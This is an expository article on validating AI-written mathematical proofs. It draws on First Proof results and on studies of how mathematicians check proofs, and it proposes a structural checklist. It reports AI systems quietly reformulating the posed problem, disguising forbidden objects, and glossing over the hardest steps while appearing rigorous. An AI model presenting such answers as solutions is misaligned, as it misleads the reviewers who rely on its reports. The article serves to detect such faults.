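# Checking AI-Written Mathematical Proofs: Logical Structure First, Then the Use of Concepts

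## What it means to check a proof written by an AI

A mathematical proof establishes a statement by arguing from assumptions and from results that mathematicians have already proved. Until recently, people wrote nearly every proof. Boldt (2026) recounts in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that around the end of 2025, large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) became much better at settling open conjectures in ordinary mathematical prose, though their proofs were sometimes wrong.

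An *AI-written proof* is a purported proof whose argument came mainly from an AI system, regardless of who edited the text afterwards. The definition includes "purported" because the reader still has to find out whether the text proves anything. *Proof validation* means judging whether an argument proves its stated conclusion, however dull or badly written it is. Refereeing for a journal is broader, because a reviewer also asks whether the result is new and whether the paper credits earlier work.

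### The parts of a proof

A short example from a first course in analysis contains most of what the vocabulary refers to.

**Statement.** Let $f$ be a continuous function from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself. Then $f$ has a fixed point, that is, a number $c$ in $[0,1]$ with $f(c)=c$.

**Proof.** Put $g(x)=f(x)-x$. Then $g$ is continuous. Since the values of $f$ lie between 0 and 1, $g(0)=f(0)\ge 0$ and $g(1)=f(1)-1\le 0$. If $g(0)=0$, then 0 is a fixed point, and if $g(1)=0$, then 1 is. Otherwise $g(0)>0>g(1)$, and by the intermediate value theorem there is a $c$ between 0 and 1 with $g(c)=0$, so $f(c)=c$.

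The proof may assume the statement's two *premises*, that $f$ is continuous and that $f$ sends $[0,1]$ into itself. A *definition* fixes the meaning of a term. The clause after "that is" defines "fixed point"; "continuous" also has a definition (roughly, small changes in $x$ produce small changes in $f(x)$), which the reader has to know already. The intermediate value theorem is a result proved elsewhere: if a continuous function on an interval of real numbers is positive at one end and negative at the other, it is zero somewhere in between. If the author had proved the two inequalities for $g$ separately beforehand, they would form a *lemma*, a smaller result used to prove a larger one.

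Each step from earlier sentences to a new one is an *inference*, and the principle that justifies it is its *warrant*. Proofs often omit warrants. For example, "Then $g$ is continuous" is stated without a reason. Its warrant is that the difference of two continuous functions is continuous, which a reader with a year of university mathematics fills in without noticing.

The *proof framework* is the overall form of the argument, in this case a direct proof that splits into cases. Another author might suppose that $f$ has no fixed point and derive a contradiction. A reviewer wants to identify the framework early because it determines what the author must prove. For instance, a proof by cases must cover every case, and a proof by induction needs a starting case and a step from each number to the next.

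### Why published proofs leave steps out

People have long left steps out of proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. One of its categories is for proofs that follow Heath's path at a different level of detail. Some of the AI proofs in this category cite postulates or "common notions" (general principles, such as that equals added to equals are equal) that Heath leaves implicit.

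Modern research papers omit far more. Mathematicians write them for specialists, who can fill in a routine step faster than they can read it, and who would lose the idea of the proof if every such step were included. Writing out every step can take many years of work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check it, and he expects it to take some 100 person-years, according to *Feedback Loops Guide AI to Proof Checking* in Communications of the ACM. Much of that time presumably goes into background theory that the original proof could cite.

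The same habit appears in a proof that Martin Hairer and Jacopo Peroni wrote for *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of research questions for testing AI systems. For one convergence claim, they say only that it "is by now standard" and cite another paper. For another claim, they cite a paper that uses a slightly different approximation and say that the differences are unimportant. The differences may well be unimportant, but a reader who wants to be sure has to read the cited paper to see why.

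An author may skip an argument only if the intended reader can fill it in or a proper proof exists elsewhere. Hairer objected to an AI answer to the same question because it relied on a result from an unpublished note that gave only a rough sketch of a proof.

So checking a proof partly means writing it. The reviewer looks for the *key steps*, which the conclusion depends on and which are neither routine nor fully justified in the text. They then attempt a *reconstruction* of each one, working out the details themselves along the author's line of reasoning to see whether the step holds. Sometimes the reviewer finds a *gap*, a necessary step with too little justification to check, or an *error*, something they can show to be false or invalid. Without the sentence about $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=0$, the proof in the example would have a gap, though one that any reader could fill, since the theorem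 as stated needs one strictly positive and one strictly negative value.

Most gaps in research papers are harder to assess. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) told their referees to treat a gap or error as minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the fix.

One kind of gap is an *unsupported premise*, a non-trivial claim that the argument depends on but the author states without proof or citation, as if everyone knew it.

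### Two layers of checking

The *structural check* determines whether the assumptions, cases, quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") and dependencies together yield the stated conclusion if every fact the proof relies on is true. The *conceptual check* determines whether those facts are true in this setting, and whether the definitions, theorems and techniques apply here and are used with their correct meaning.

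Suppose the example ended with "so there is a number $c$ that every such $f$ fixes". The sentences before it are still correct, but they show only that for every $f$ there is some $c$ that $f$ fixes. The new ending requires one $c$ that works for every $f$. No such number exists, because the constant function 0 fixes only 0 and the constant function 1 fixes only 1. This fault is structural, and a reader can spot it without knowing anything about continuity.

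Suppose somebody reuses the original proof, word for word, for functions defined only on the rational numbers (the fractions) between 0 and 1. The structure is the same, but the result is false. The function $f(x)=1-x^2$ is continuous and sends fractions in this range to fractions in this range, but the only solution of $1-x^2=x$ there is $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, about 0.618, which is not a fraction. To find the error, a reader has to know that the intermediate value theorem requires a number system with no gaps, such as the real numbers, and so fails for the rationals.

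Structure comes first because it usually takes less effort to check and because it shows where to focus the conceptual check. In the example, it shows that nearly everything depends on one citation. The two layers overlap: the second fault could also count as structural if the theorem's requirement is treated as a missing premise. The label matters little as long as one of the two checks catches the problem. But sound structure is no evidence that a proof uses its concepts correctly. Hairer, for example, saw a model correctly deduce a wrong answer from a false premise.

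A *proof assistant* is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language against fixed logical rules. Many mathematicians use one called Lean. Translating a statement or proof into such a language is called *formalisation*. The user cannot leave a step for the reader to take on trust. As Communications of the ACM explains, someone who wants to postpone a step in Lean marks the place with the keyword "sorry", and that part of the proof counts as unfinished. A proof assistant would also reject an application of the intermediate value theorem to the rationals, so it checks much of the use of concepts as well as the logical structure. Boldt points out that whether the formal statement matches the one the mathematician had in mind is a separate question.

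### First Proof

Much of the public evidence about AI-written research proofs comes from First Proof, which Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians began in February 2026. They published ten questions from their own research, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas from larger works. Each had a human proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online, so a system could not look it up. The team posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February; until then, anyone could try the questions on any system. The team had already tried about twenty candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. On 4 and 5 February they gave the final ten to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, with one prompt that allowed web search and one that discouraged it. The mathematician who had set each question then commented on the best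 answers. These comments are not grades, as the team had no formal marking scheme and said that the set was not yet a benchmark. Judging by the comments, two of the ten best answers were correct or essentially so, and one of these improved on the human solution by requiring less computation.

The later rounds were stricter. For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran four systems on ten new problems without human help. Thirty specialists reviewed the answers under random animal names, with at least two reviewers per answer, and rated each one as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. They gave most weight to correctness and were instructed to rate a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. In the October round, according to First Proof (2026), the best of five systems answered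 nine of ten problems correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. The February answers are therefore little evidence of what AI systems can do now, but they are still a useful, well-documented collection of ways a text can resemble a proof without being one.

### What is different when an AI wrote the text

The first difficulty is that an AI-written text can look like a proof without being one, because, as Boldt argues, language models learn to produce text that statistically matches proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the February questions. None of the proofs was correct, and each contained at least one unsupported premise, sometimes introduced as a "fundamental result" and sometimes used without announcement. The study cannot establish how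 often this happens in the strongest systems, because it covers only eight proofs from a model well below the frontier, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited the proofs themselves.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the June referees saw a similar problem in better AI solutions, which tended to treat routine parts meticulously and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Hairer and Peroni also wrote "standard", so the word alone doesn't show that a proof has a gap. But pages of careful detail may surround a gap, so the reviewer can't use the level of detail as a rough guide to where the difficulty lies. Boldt suspects that AI solutions handle routine steps more carefully because those steps recur in the training data while new ones do not, which is plausible but untested. Fluent writing isn't necessarily good exposition either. First Proof reports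 that in October a third of the answers from the top system received negative average scores for their writing.

The second difficulty is that the reader of an AI-written proof has no author's record to rely on. A reader of a specialist's paper knows what else that person has proved, can write to them with questions, and can expect them to care about being wrong in public. Human authors also sometimes volunteer their doubts. In 2020, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn asked for help checking a long proof by him and Dustin Clausen because he had lost confidence that he could grasp all its subtleties. AI systems do sometimes report that they have no answer, as ChatGPT 5.2 Pro did for one question in February. But in October First Proof still introduced negative marks, so that a system would score higher by returning nothing than by returning something wrong.

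The person who submits an AI-written proof can vouch for it if they understand it. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes an argument that emerges after hundreds or perhaps thousands of prompts, and asks who contributed what. Boldt wants the human author to take full responsibility for correctness, which he thinks requires fully understanding every argument. He also complains that several announcements of AI results in 2026 omitted the exact model version or the prompt.

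The number of papers to check has also grown. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. These figures cover all fields, and AI tools, which arXiv's staff count among the causes, explain only part of the increase. From 1 October arXiv limited each author to two papers a month (RMF24, *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*), but it still received 42,000 new papers that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI alone posted 722 mathematical manuscripts. L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés* reports that, in the view of Peter Woit of Columbia University, many experts would have to spend months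 checking them, even if every one turned out to be correct.

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) notes in its introduction that such papers have become easy to produce but are still hard to referee. A reviewer who is short of time is more likely to make two kinds of error: *false acceptance*, passing a flawed proof, and *false rejection*, refusing a sound one. Both errors predate AI. The mathematical literature already contained mistakes, some in peer-reviewed papers.

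## How mathematicians check proofs written by people

Mathematicians also tend to check the structure of a student's or colleague's proof before its details. Much of the evidence for this comes from one small study. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) individually asked eight mathematics professors to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments. All were active researchers at one regional university in the southern United States and had refereed papers for journals. The arguments came from number theory, which none of them specialised in, though three did research that involved it.

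### The arguments

Four of the arguments came from students. Selden and Selden (2003) had already used them in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* to study whether undergraduates can recognise a proof. Each is an attempt to prove that, for any positive integer $n$, if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then $n$ is too.

- The *odd–even argument* treats odd $n^2$ and even $n^2$ as separate cases. It uses the letter $n$ for two different numbers in one equation and makes several other mistakes.
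- The *contradiction argument* supposes that $n$ is not a multiple of 3, so that $n$ is either $3k+1$ or $3k+2$. In both cases $n^2$ is one more than a multiple of 3, which contradicts the premise. This proof is correct but clumsily written.
- The *factor argument* writes $n^2=3x$, rewrites this as $n\cdot n=3x$, and concludes at once that 3 divides $n$.
- The *circular argument* starts from the premise that $n^2$ is a multiple of 3 and continues "Then $n=3m$". After some algebra it concludes that $n$ is a multiple of 3.

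The other four arguments were at about the level of an advanced undergraduate course, and Weber asked the professors to read them as submissions to an expository journal. Three were correct, including two that the *American Mathematical Monthly* had published. Weber wrote the fourth himself and deliberately put an error in it. This *primes argument* is meant to show that there are infinitely many primes of the form $4k+1$, such as 5, 13 and 17. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many. Multiplying them all together and adding 4 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and is not divisible by any prime on the list. The argument then relies on the claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which is false because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3.

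The professors had 45 minutes for the harder arguments. Only two of them read all four arguments, and five got no further than the first two.

### Structure first

Seven of the eight professors first identified the proof framework, mainly by checking which assumptions the author made, and then went through the proof line by line. The eighth always started with the line-by-line check.

One professor read the opening of the contradiction argument, named the method, and checked that the author had negated the right statement before looking at any algebra. Another noticed that the odd–even argument began by assuming that $n^2$ is odd, an assumption that isn't in the theorem. He guessed that the author was splitting the proof into cases and looked further down the page for the even case before reading on.

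Checking logical structure first can save a lot of work. All eight professors rejected the circular argument. One rejected it at the second line because "you're assuming the conclusion", so he didn't need to check the algebra that followed.

Selden and Selden's eight undergraduates did much worse on the same text. On first reading, four accepted the circular argument as a proof, two were unsure and two rejected it. Most of the students tried to check each line against the lines before it, and most of the errors they found were local, such as a misused letter. Selden and Selden conclude that the students mainly checked details instead of looking for faults in the overall structure. By the end of the interviews, seven of the eight rejected the circular argument, and correct judgments across all four arguments rose from 15 to 26 out of 32. By then the students had reread the arguments, and the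 interviewer, who also taught their course, had kept asking them questions. With so few students, it is hard to separate the effect of rereading from that of the questions.

### Line by line

Weber counted 225 times when a professor read an assertion that he or she could reasonably judge. The professors accepted 122 at once, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. In the other 77 cases, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the assertion. Of these 77 cases, 71 came from the harder arguments.

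| How the professors justified the 77 assertions | Cases |
|---|---|
| A full sub-proof | 15 |
| An informal argument from the properties of the objects | 33 |
| Examples only | 19 |
| Other reasons | 10 |

The professors wrote or spoke a complete proof of a doubtful step in only about one in five cases. More often they saw roughly why the step should hold and moved on.

Two professors checked the same line in different ways. The line says that a number with remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. Such a number is odd, so it could only be the square of an odd number. One professor therefore worked out $(2k+1)^2=4(k^2+k)+1$, which always leaves remainder 1, and this proves the line. The other professor squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw that the remainders were always 0 or 1, tried 24 as a further test, and accepted the line.

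The 19 cases that rested on examples varied in risk. In seven of them, the professor worked through one example and saw that the same reasoning would work for every other number. For instance, one line pairs each divisor $d$ of $n$ with $n/d$. A professor who didn't follow it tried $n=8$, where 1 pairs with 8 and 2 pairs with 4, and saw why one member of each pair must lie below $\sqrt 8$. This is close to a proof, since nothing in it depends on the choice of 8. In four other cases the professor noticed a pattern in several examples, and in six the professor looked for a counterexample and found none. In the remaining two, a single example convinced the professor. One accepted that $3^a+1$ leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even $a$ after trying only $a=2$. That example doesn't prove the claim, which is true because $3^2=9$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 and so does every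 power of 9.

No mathematician would accept a new theorem on the basis of examples alone. Weber suggests that the professors may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs, or that they only wanted enough confidence to keep reading. He didn't ask them how certain they were, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

The study therefore shows that the professors checked structure first, but not that they checked concepts in a separate third phase. They used their knowledge of the concepts during the line-by-line reading, to supply missing warrants and choose sensible tests. For example, one professor tested the claim that every positive integer is a power of 2 times an odd number by trying powers of 2, then odd numbers, and then an even number that is not a power of 2, which covers the different ways the claim could fail. The professors also needed this knowledge to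 judge the primes argument. Its framework is sound for a proof by contradiction, but all eight professors rejected it because one line in the middle is false. Treating the conceptual check as a separate layer is a way to organise a review, and goes beyond what Weber observed.

How much a reader can do in this phase depends on how well they know the field. One professor, an analyst, said that in analysis he had a large stock of examples and counterexamples and could trust his sense of whether an argument would work, but that in number theory he had to check every step logically. Yet he had accepted the line about perfect squares after five examples, so mathematicians evidently don't always read proofs the way they say they do.

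The study also had a small sample of eight professors from one university. None of them spent more than twenty minutes on any argument, whereas a referee may spend weeks, and the short time probably affected some verdicts. Four of the eight could not decide whether one line of a published, correct proof was justified, and only one of these four was willing to call the proof even "probably valid".

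### Where experts disagree

Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians agree to a remarkable degree on whether an argument at this level is a proof, apart from modest concerns about style or completeness. The professors in Weber's study mostly agreed with each other, but five called the factor argument invalid, two called it valid, and one declined to judge.

The eight professors agreed about the mathematics. They all noticed that the step from $n\cdot n=3x$ to "3 divides $n$" is correct if the reader supplies the standard theorem that a prime dividing a product of two integers divides at least one of them. But they didn't know whether the student was allowed to use the theorem. One reasoned that the exercise would be silly for a class that had already proved the theorem, so the student probably couldn't use it, and the proof had an unjustified leap. Another said that the argument would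 be fine in general but not from a student who had yet to see the theorem.

A reader thus has to check both that a theorem is true and that the intended audience may take it as established. The same issue arises in research, where Hairer objected to the AI answer because it relied on an unpublished note.

Even a judgment about a proof's logical structure can depend on how charitably the reader interprets a line. Like the factor argument, the circular argument goes from "$n^2$ is a multiple of 3" to "$n$ is a multiple of 3" without giving a reason, and the same theorem about primes would justify the step. But the professors read "Then $n=3m$" in the circular argument as an assumption, and the last step of the factor argument as an inference with a missing warrant. The layout probably explains much of this difference. The factor argument puts $n\cdot n=3x$ directly before its conclusion, which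 brings the theorem to mind, whereas the circular argument states its conclusion early and then does algebra that leads back to it.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, found more disagreement. They gave six arguments to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Each participant read the arguments alone on a screen, with no time limit, and had to choose "valid" or "invalid" for each. Five of the six arguments had also appeared in Weber's study.

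| Argument | Accepted by Weber's 8 professors | Accepted by the 12 Loughborough mathematicians | Accepted by the 18 undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd–even | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Contradiction | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Factor | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Circular | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Primes | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All 20 mathematicians rejected the odd–even, circular and primes arguments, which have clear mistakes. They disagreed about the contradiction and factor arguments, where the complaint was that the author explained too little or explained badly. One of the five who rejected the contradiction argument said it had most of the ingredients of a proof, but not in the right order.

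The sixth argument, which was new, split the Loughborough mathematicians six to six. It aims to show that the integral of $1/x$ is $\ln x+c$. For any $k$ other than $-1$, the integral of $x^k$ is

$$\frac{x^{k+1}-1}{k+1}+c,$$

and the argument lets $k$ approach $-1$, at which point the fraction approaches $\ln x$. One mathematician objected that she couldn't tell how the author was defining the logarithm and the exponential function. Textbooks often define the logarithm as the integral of $1/x$, in which case there would be little left to prove, and the author would have to derive the properties of $e$ in the right order. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions. The final step also carries a limit through an integral without a reason, which is safe here but not in general.

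Inglis and Alcock give two possible explanations for such splits. Some mathematicians may simply have missed problems that others saw, in which case a short conversation should settle the disagreement. Or mathematicians may have different standards for how much an author must spell out. Selden and Selden's experience suggests that agreement comes quickly. They report that two mathematicians who disagree about a proof usually expand it together until they accept the longer version or find a mistake they can't fix. Neither study had disagreeing readers discuss a proof with each other, so this remains untested. But a reviewer who sees two conflicting reports on a proof should first check whether either report identifies a false step.

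### Do mathematicians look ahead?

Several of Weber's professors said in interviews that they first read through a proof quickly for an overview and then go back for the details. Inglis and Alcock tested this with cameras in the screen that recorded where each person was looking. Someone who begins with a quick overview should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it after 50% of their total reading time, and the undergraduates after 66%. The figures were almost the same for the contradiction argument alone, which has two cases and therefore more structure to survey.

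Inglis and Alcock also report that Weber told them his own recordings contained no example of a professor skimming an argument first. This is a real challenge to the professors' descriptions of themselves, but less of one to the two phases Weber described, because a reader can often identify the proof framework without seeing the whole text. For example, "Suppose to the contrary" in the first line indicates a proof by contradiction. The professor who looked for the even case did look ahead, but only for that case. The two studies are consistent if mathematicians identify the framework from the opening assumptions and a few targeted glances. Eye movements can't confirm this, because they show where a person looked but not what the person was thinking.

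The mismatch could have other explanations. The professors may have been describing how they read to understand a proof, which could differ from how they read to check one. The arguments may also have been too short to need an overview, since even the primes argument has only nine lines. Or the professors may have been wrong about their habits. One Loughborough mathematician said after the experiment that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements during the experiment showed otherwise. Inglis and Alcock leave open what mathematicians do with research papers, where an overview would be much more useful.

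The recordings were more informative about the line-by-line phase. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. They also spent 45% of their time on formulas, while the undergraduates spent 55%. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for unstated warrants. To test this, they marked which lines of the primes argument needed a warrant to connect them to the line before, and counted how often readers went from a line back to the previous one and returned. Both groups did this more where a warrant was needed, but the difference was larger for the mathematicians, who made 14.9 extra returns on average against the undergraduates' 5.0. This supports the suspicion only weakly, because the result comes from a single argument and was barely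 significant ($p=0.046$).

### Reading for the main idea

Long proofs may call for a different approach. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine successful mathematicians at a large American research university about how they read published proofs. They identified three strategies from these interviews, Weber's earlier study and the philosophical literature: trusting the mathematicians who have already checked the proof, reading line by line, and *modular reading*, in which the reader groups many steps into a few larger methods and asks whether those methods together would prove the theorem.

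One of the nine mathematicians said he asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would have to show, then finds the main idea and sees whether it works. If it does, he expects the details will probably work too. He doesn't always check every step, even as a referee, because he doesn't have time. Another mathematician tries to see how the lemmas of a long proof fit together, and a third strips unnecessary assumptions from a technical lemma until he can see what it really means.

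Weber and Mejia-Ramos give a simple reason why line-by-line reading alone may not be enough. Suppose a proof has $n$ steps and the reader is confident to degree $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct. If the steps are independent, the reader's confidence in the whole proof is the product

$$p_1p_2\cdots p_n.$$

If a proof has 100 steps and the reader is 99% confident in each, multiplying these confidences gives about 37% for the whole proof. The reader can raise this figure by finding the least certain steps and proving them in more detail, which is what a reconstruction does. But mathematicians are often far more confident than this in long proofs, so they presumably have other evidence. Weber and Mejia-Ramos think some of that evidence comes from judging the proof's main methods. They cite estimates that half of all published proofs contain logical errors while most published theorems are true,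 which would make sense if the errors are mostly in details that another mathematician could repair.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimates are rough, and the interviews are again self-reports. Inglis and Alcock saw no sign of modular reading in their recordings, though short arguments give readers little reason to read that way. The strategy also assumes that an author who has the right idea can carry out the details. This is often a reasonable assumption about an experienced specialist, but the reader has to know something about the author to make it.

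All nine mathematicians also said that examples make them more confident that a proof is correct, and six use examples to understand a proof. When one of them is badly stuck, he works through the general proof in one column and applies the same technique to a special case in another. This is more demanding than checking that the theorem holds for a few numbers, because it tests the proof's method as well as its conclusion.

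### The author's reputation

In principle, it shouldn't matter who wrote a proof. Selden and Selden believe that mathematicians try to follow this principle. They think a mathematician may trust a theorem because a well-known colleague proved it, but will still read the proof as if the theorem were in doubt.

In Weber's interviews, six of eight professors said that they would not check a student's proof in the same way as a mathematician's. One difference is that a student may leave out less, having fewer theorems to draw on. Four professors also said that they were more likely to assume that a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. One of them explained that he would assume a trusted colleague's steps were probably correct and that he had to work hard to justify them. Another said that he would never finish his grading if he gave every student the same benefit of the doubt.

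An author's reputation affects how much effort a reader puts into repairing a gap in a proof. Readers don't have this guide when the author is an AI system. Reputation can also mislead readers, who may fill a gap in a trusted author's proof with an argument the author never had, or reject a sound proof by someone they don't trust because one step looked odd.

Reputation also affects whether mathematicians check a proof at all. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians, and two said they don't read published proofs to check whether they are correct. Weber and Mejia-Ramos also recall a mathematician who believed that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, must be right. He reasoned that the many experts who had examined it would have found any mistake, and that Perelman's earlier work had been reliable.

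How common this attitude is depends on which mathematicians are surveyed. In a 2014 survey of 118 American mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. But Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians’ Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, point out that only 28% of those respondents were faculty members and that more than half had never refereed a paper. They surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a leading research institute in Germany. Most were professors, and at least 191 had refereed three or more papers. The survey asked when they accept a theorem as valid in their own work. On average, they agreed strongly with checking its proof step by step. They agreed only moderately with checking part of the proof, relying on the many mathematicians who had already checked it,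 and relying on a journal, which came last.

Dreher and Heinze warn that respondents may have given the answers that sounded most respectable. Still, a minority rejected every criterion except checking the proof step by step themselves, and full professors relied less on journals and on other mathematicians than postdocs did. Only seven respondents had never refereed a paper, but they trusted journals considerably more than the experienced referees did. This difference makes sense because someone who has refereed several papers knows how much a referee can leave unchecked.

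## Checking the logical structure

Most of Weber's professors identified the proof framework before reading line by line, and with arguments of a few lines they could do this in their heads. AI-written proofs of research results are often longer (Abouzaid and colleagues allowed twelve pages per answer in June), so the reviewer has to write the structure down. The structural check breaks down into seven steps:

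1. Compare the statement that the author proves with the statement in the question, clause by clause.
2. Name the proof framework and write down what it requires the author to show.
3. List the assumptions and note where each one stops applying.
4. Draw a graph of which statements the author uses to prove which others, and look for loops.
5. Write out the quantifiers in the main steps, and the order in which the author chooses each quantity.
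6. Check that the cases cover everything.
7. Try to derive the theorem from the lemmas alone.

No study has measured how many faults a reviewer finds with such a list. But mathematicians who examined AI-written proofs in 2026 reported faults that most of these steps would reveal.

### Comparing the statement with the question

Lauren Williams of Harvard University set Question 3 of First Proof's February round. It concerns a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A *stationary distribution* assigns the states probabilities that stay the same after a step of the chain. Williams defined a distribution using two families of polynomials, the interpolation ASEP and interpolation Macdonald polynomials, and asked whether it is the stationary distribution of some nontrivial chain. "Nontrivial" meant that the description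 of the transition probabilities must not use the interpolation ASEP polynomials.

The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe for building a chain with any desired stationary distribution $\pi$. In its simplest form, the algorithm picks a candidate state $b$ at random when the chain is in state $a$, and moves there with probability $\min(1,\pi(b)/\pi(a))$. If the algorithm is as likely to pick $b$ from $a$ as $a$ from $b$, then

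$$\pi(a)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)=\min(\pi(a),\pi(b))=\pi(b)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\right).$$

Moves from $a$ to $b$ therefore balance moves from $b$ to $a$, so $\pi$ is stationary. This argument is correct, but the transition probabilities contain $\pi$, and therefore the polynomials that Williams had ruled out. In other answers, the systems changed the problem by replacing the interpolation polynomials with ordinary ASEP and Macdonald polynomials, for which Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published a suitable chain.

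A clause-by-clause comparison catches the plain Metropolis–Hastings answer, because the reviewer looks for where the author meets the nontriviality condition and doesn't find it. It also catches the changed polynomials if the reviewer compares definitions as well as names. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems sometimes wrote the forbidden polynomials as an equivalent formula, which is harder to catch because only a reader who knows that formula would recognise it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this type of failure "silent problem reformulation" and acknowledge that neither of their automated checks, one for citations and one for unsupported premises, can detect it.

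A reviewer can't tell from the comparison whether the author has reached the right answer. In June one system argued for "no" on a problem where the answer is "yes". It also added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of the text verifying it. A reviewer would notice the extra hypothesis in the comparison, but the wrong answer would look like a legitimate response to the question.

### The framework and the assumptions

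Even a good short proof can leave its framework unstated. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport illustrates this with a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The result is that if $f'(x)>0$ for all $x$ in an interval, then $f$ is increasing on that interval. Spivak takes two points $a<b$ in the interval and applies the mean value theorem, which gives an $x$ between them with

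$$f'(x)=\frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}.$$

Since the left side is positive, $f(b)>f(a)$.

Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, rewrites this proof as numbered steps and gives a reason for each one. He can't justify the first step, "Let $a$ and $b$ be two points in the interval", because an interval in Spivak's sense may contain only one point or none. The proof also never explains why its last line establishes the result. Lamport solves both problems by first stating that it suffices to assume that $a$ and $b$ are points in the interval with $a<b$, and to prove $f(b)>f(a)$. This statement follows from the definition of an increasing function.

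Mathematicians supply the "it suffices" sentence without thinking, and Lamport says he wouldn't normally structure such a simple proof. In a longer AI-written proof, the sentence is worth writing out. For a proof by contradiction, the sentence is "It suffices to assume the negation of the theorem and derive something false", with the negation stated in full so the reviewer can check that the author has negated the right statement. Lamport also requires every proof to end with the statement it is meant to prove, which makes it harder for an author to stop at a similar but weaker result. A proof with a correct framework can still contain a false line, as Weber's primes argument did.

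Each assumption also has a *scope*, the part of the proof in which the author may use it. For example, an author might prove the fixed-point theorem from the introduction by contradiction, starting with "Suppose $f$ has no fixed point". The author may use anything derived from that assumption only until reaching the contradiction. If a later section uses one of those results as an established fact, the proof has an error. Lamport points out that in ordinary prose an assumption holds until some unspecified later point, so the reviewer often has to decide where the author meant it to end.

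A reader can also use the list of assumptions to find premises that the author never uses. Question 4 in February asked about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, who set the question, noticed that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempt at the general case never used the fact that the operation in the question preserves real roots. The inequality is false for arbitrary polynomials, so any valid proof has to use this fact. Srivastava could therefore say, without relying on any particular faulty line, that the strategy must fail.

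Shmuel Weinberger of the University of Chicago used a similar argument on Question 7, which asks whether a certain kind of group can be the fundamental group of a certain kind of manifold. The AI proofs of a negative answer used only two general properties of the manifold. Weinberger knew of a construction by Fowler that has both properties in the form the proofs needed and still has such a group as its fundamental group, so no argument from those two properties alone can prove the negative answer.

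A theorem sometimes holds without one of its premises, so an unused premise isn't always a sign of trouble. To tell whether the theorem depends on the premise, the reviewer needs a counterexample like Fowler's, and finding one takes knowledge of the field. An author can also mention a premise without really using it, and a simple list won't show this.

### The dependency graph

Lamport first wrote proofs the way most mathematicians do, as a series of lemmas with prose arguments. In a note on his article *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that he got lost in the details and could no longer tell what he had and hadn't proved. A dependency graph keeps track of this. Each statement is a node, and an arrow from $u$ to $v$ means the author uses $u$ to derive $v$.

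Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, defines the arrows this way and distinguishes them from citations, since an author may mention a lemma without relying on it. Park's graphs also include unnumbered equations, local assumptions and claims in running prose. This matters for AI-written proofs because an unsupported premise may appear in a sentence between two numbered lemmas. Park proposes using the graphs to direct a reviewer's attention, but has not yet tested whether they help.

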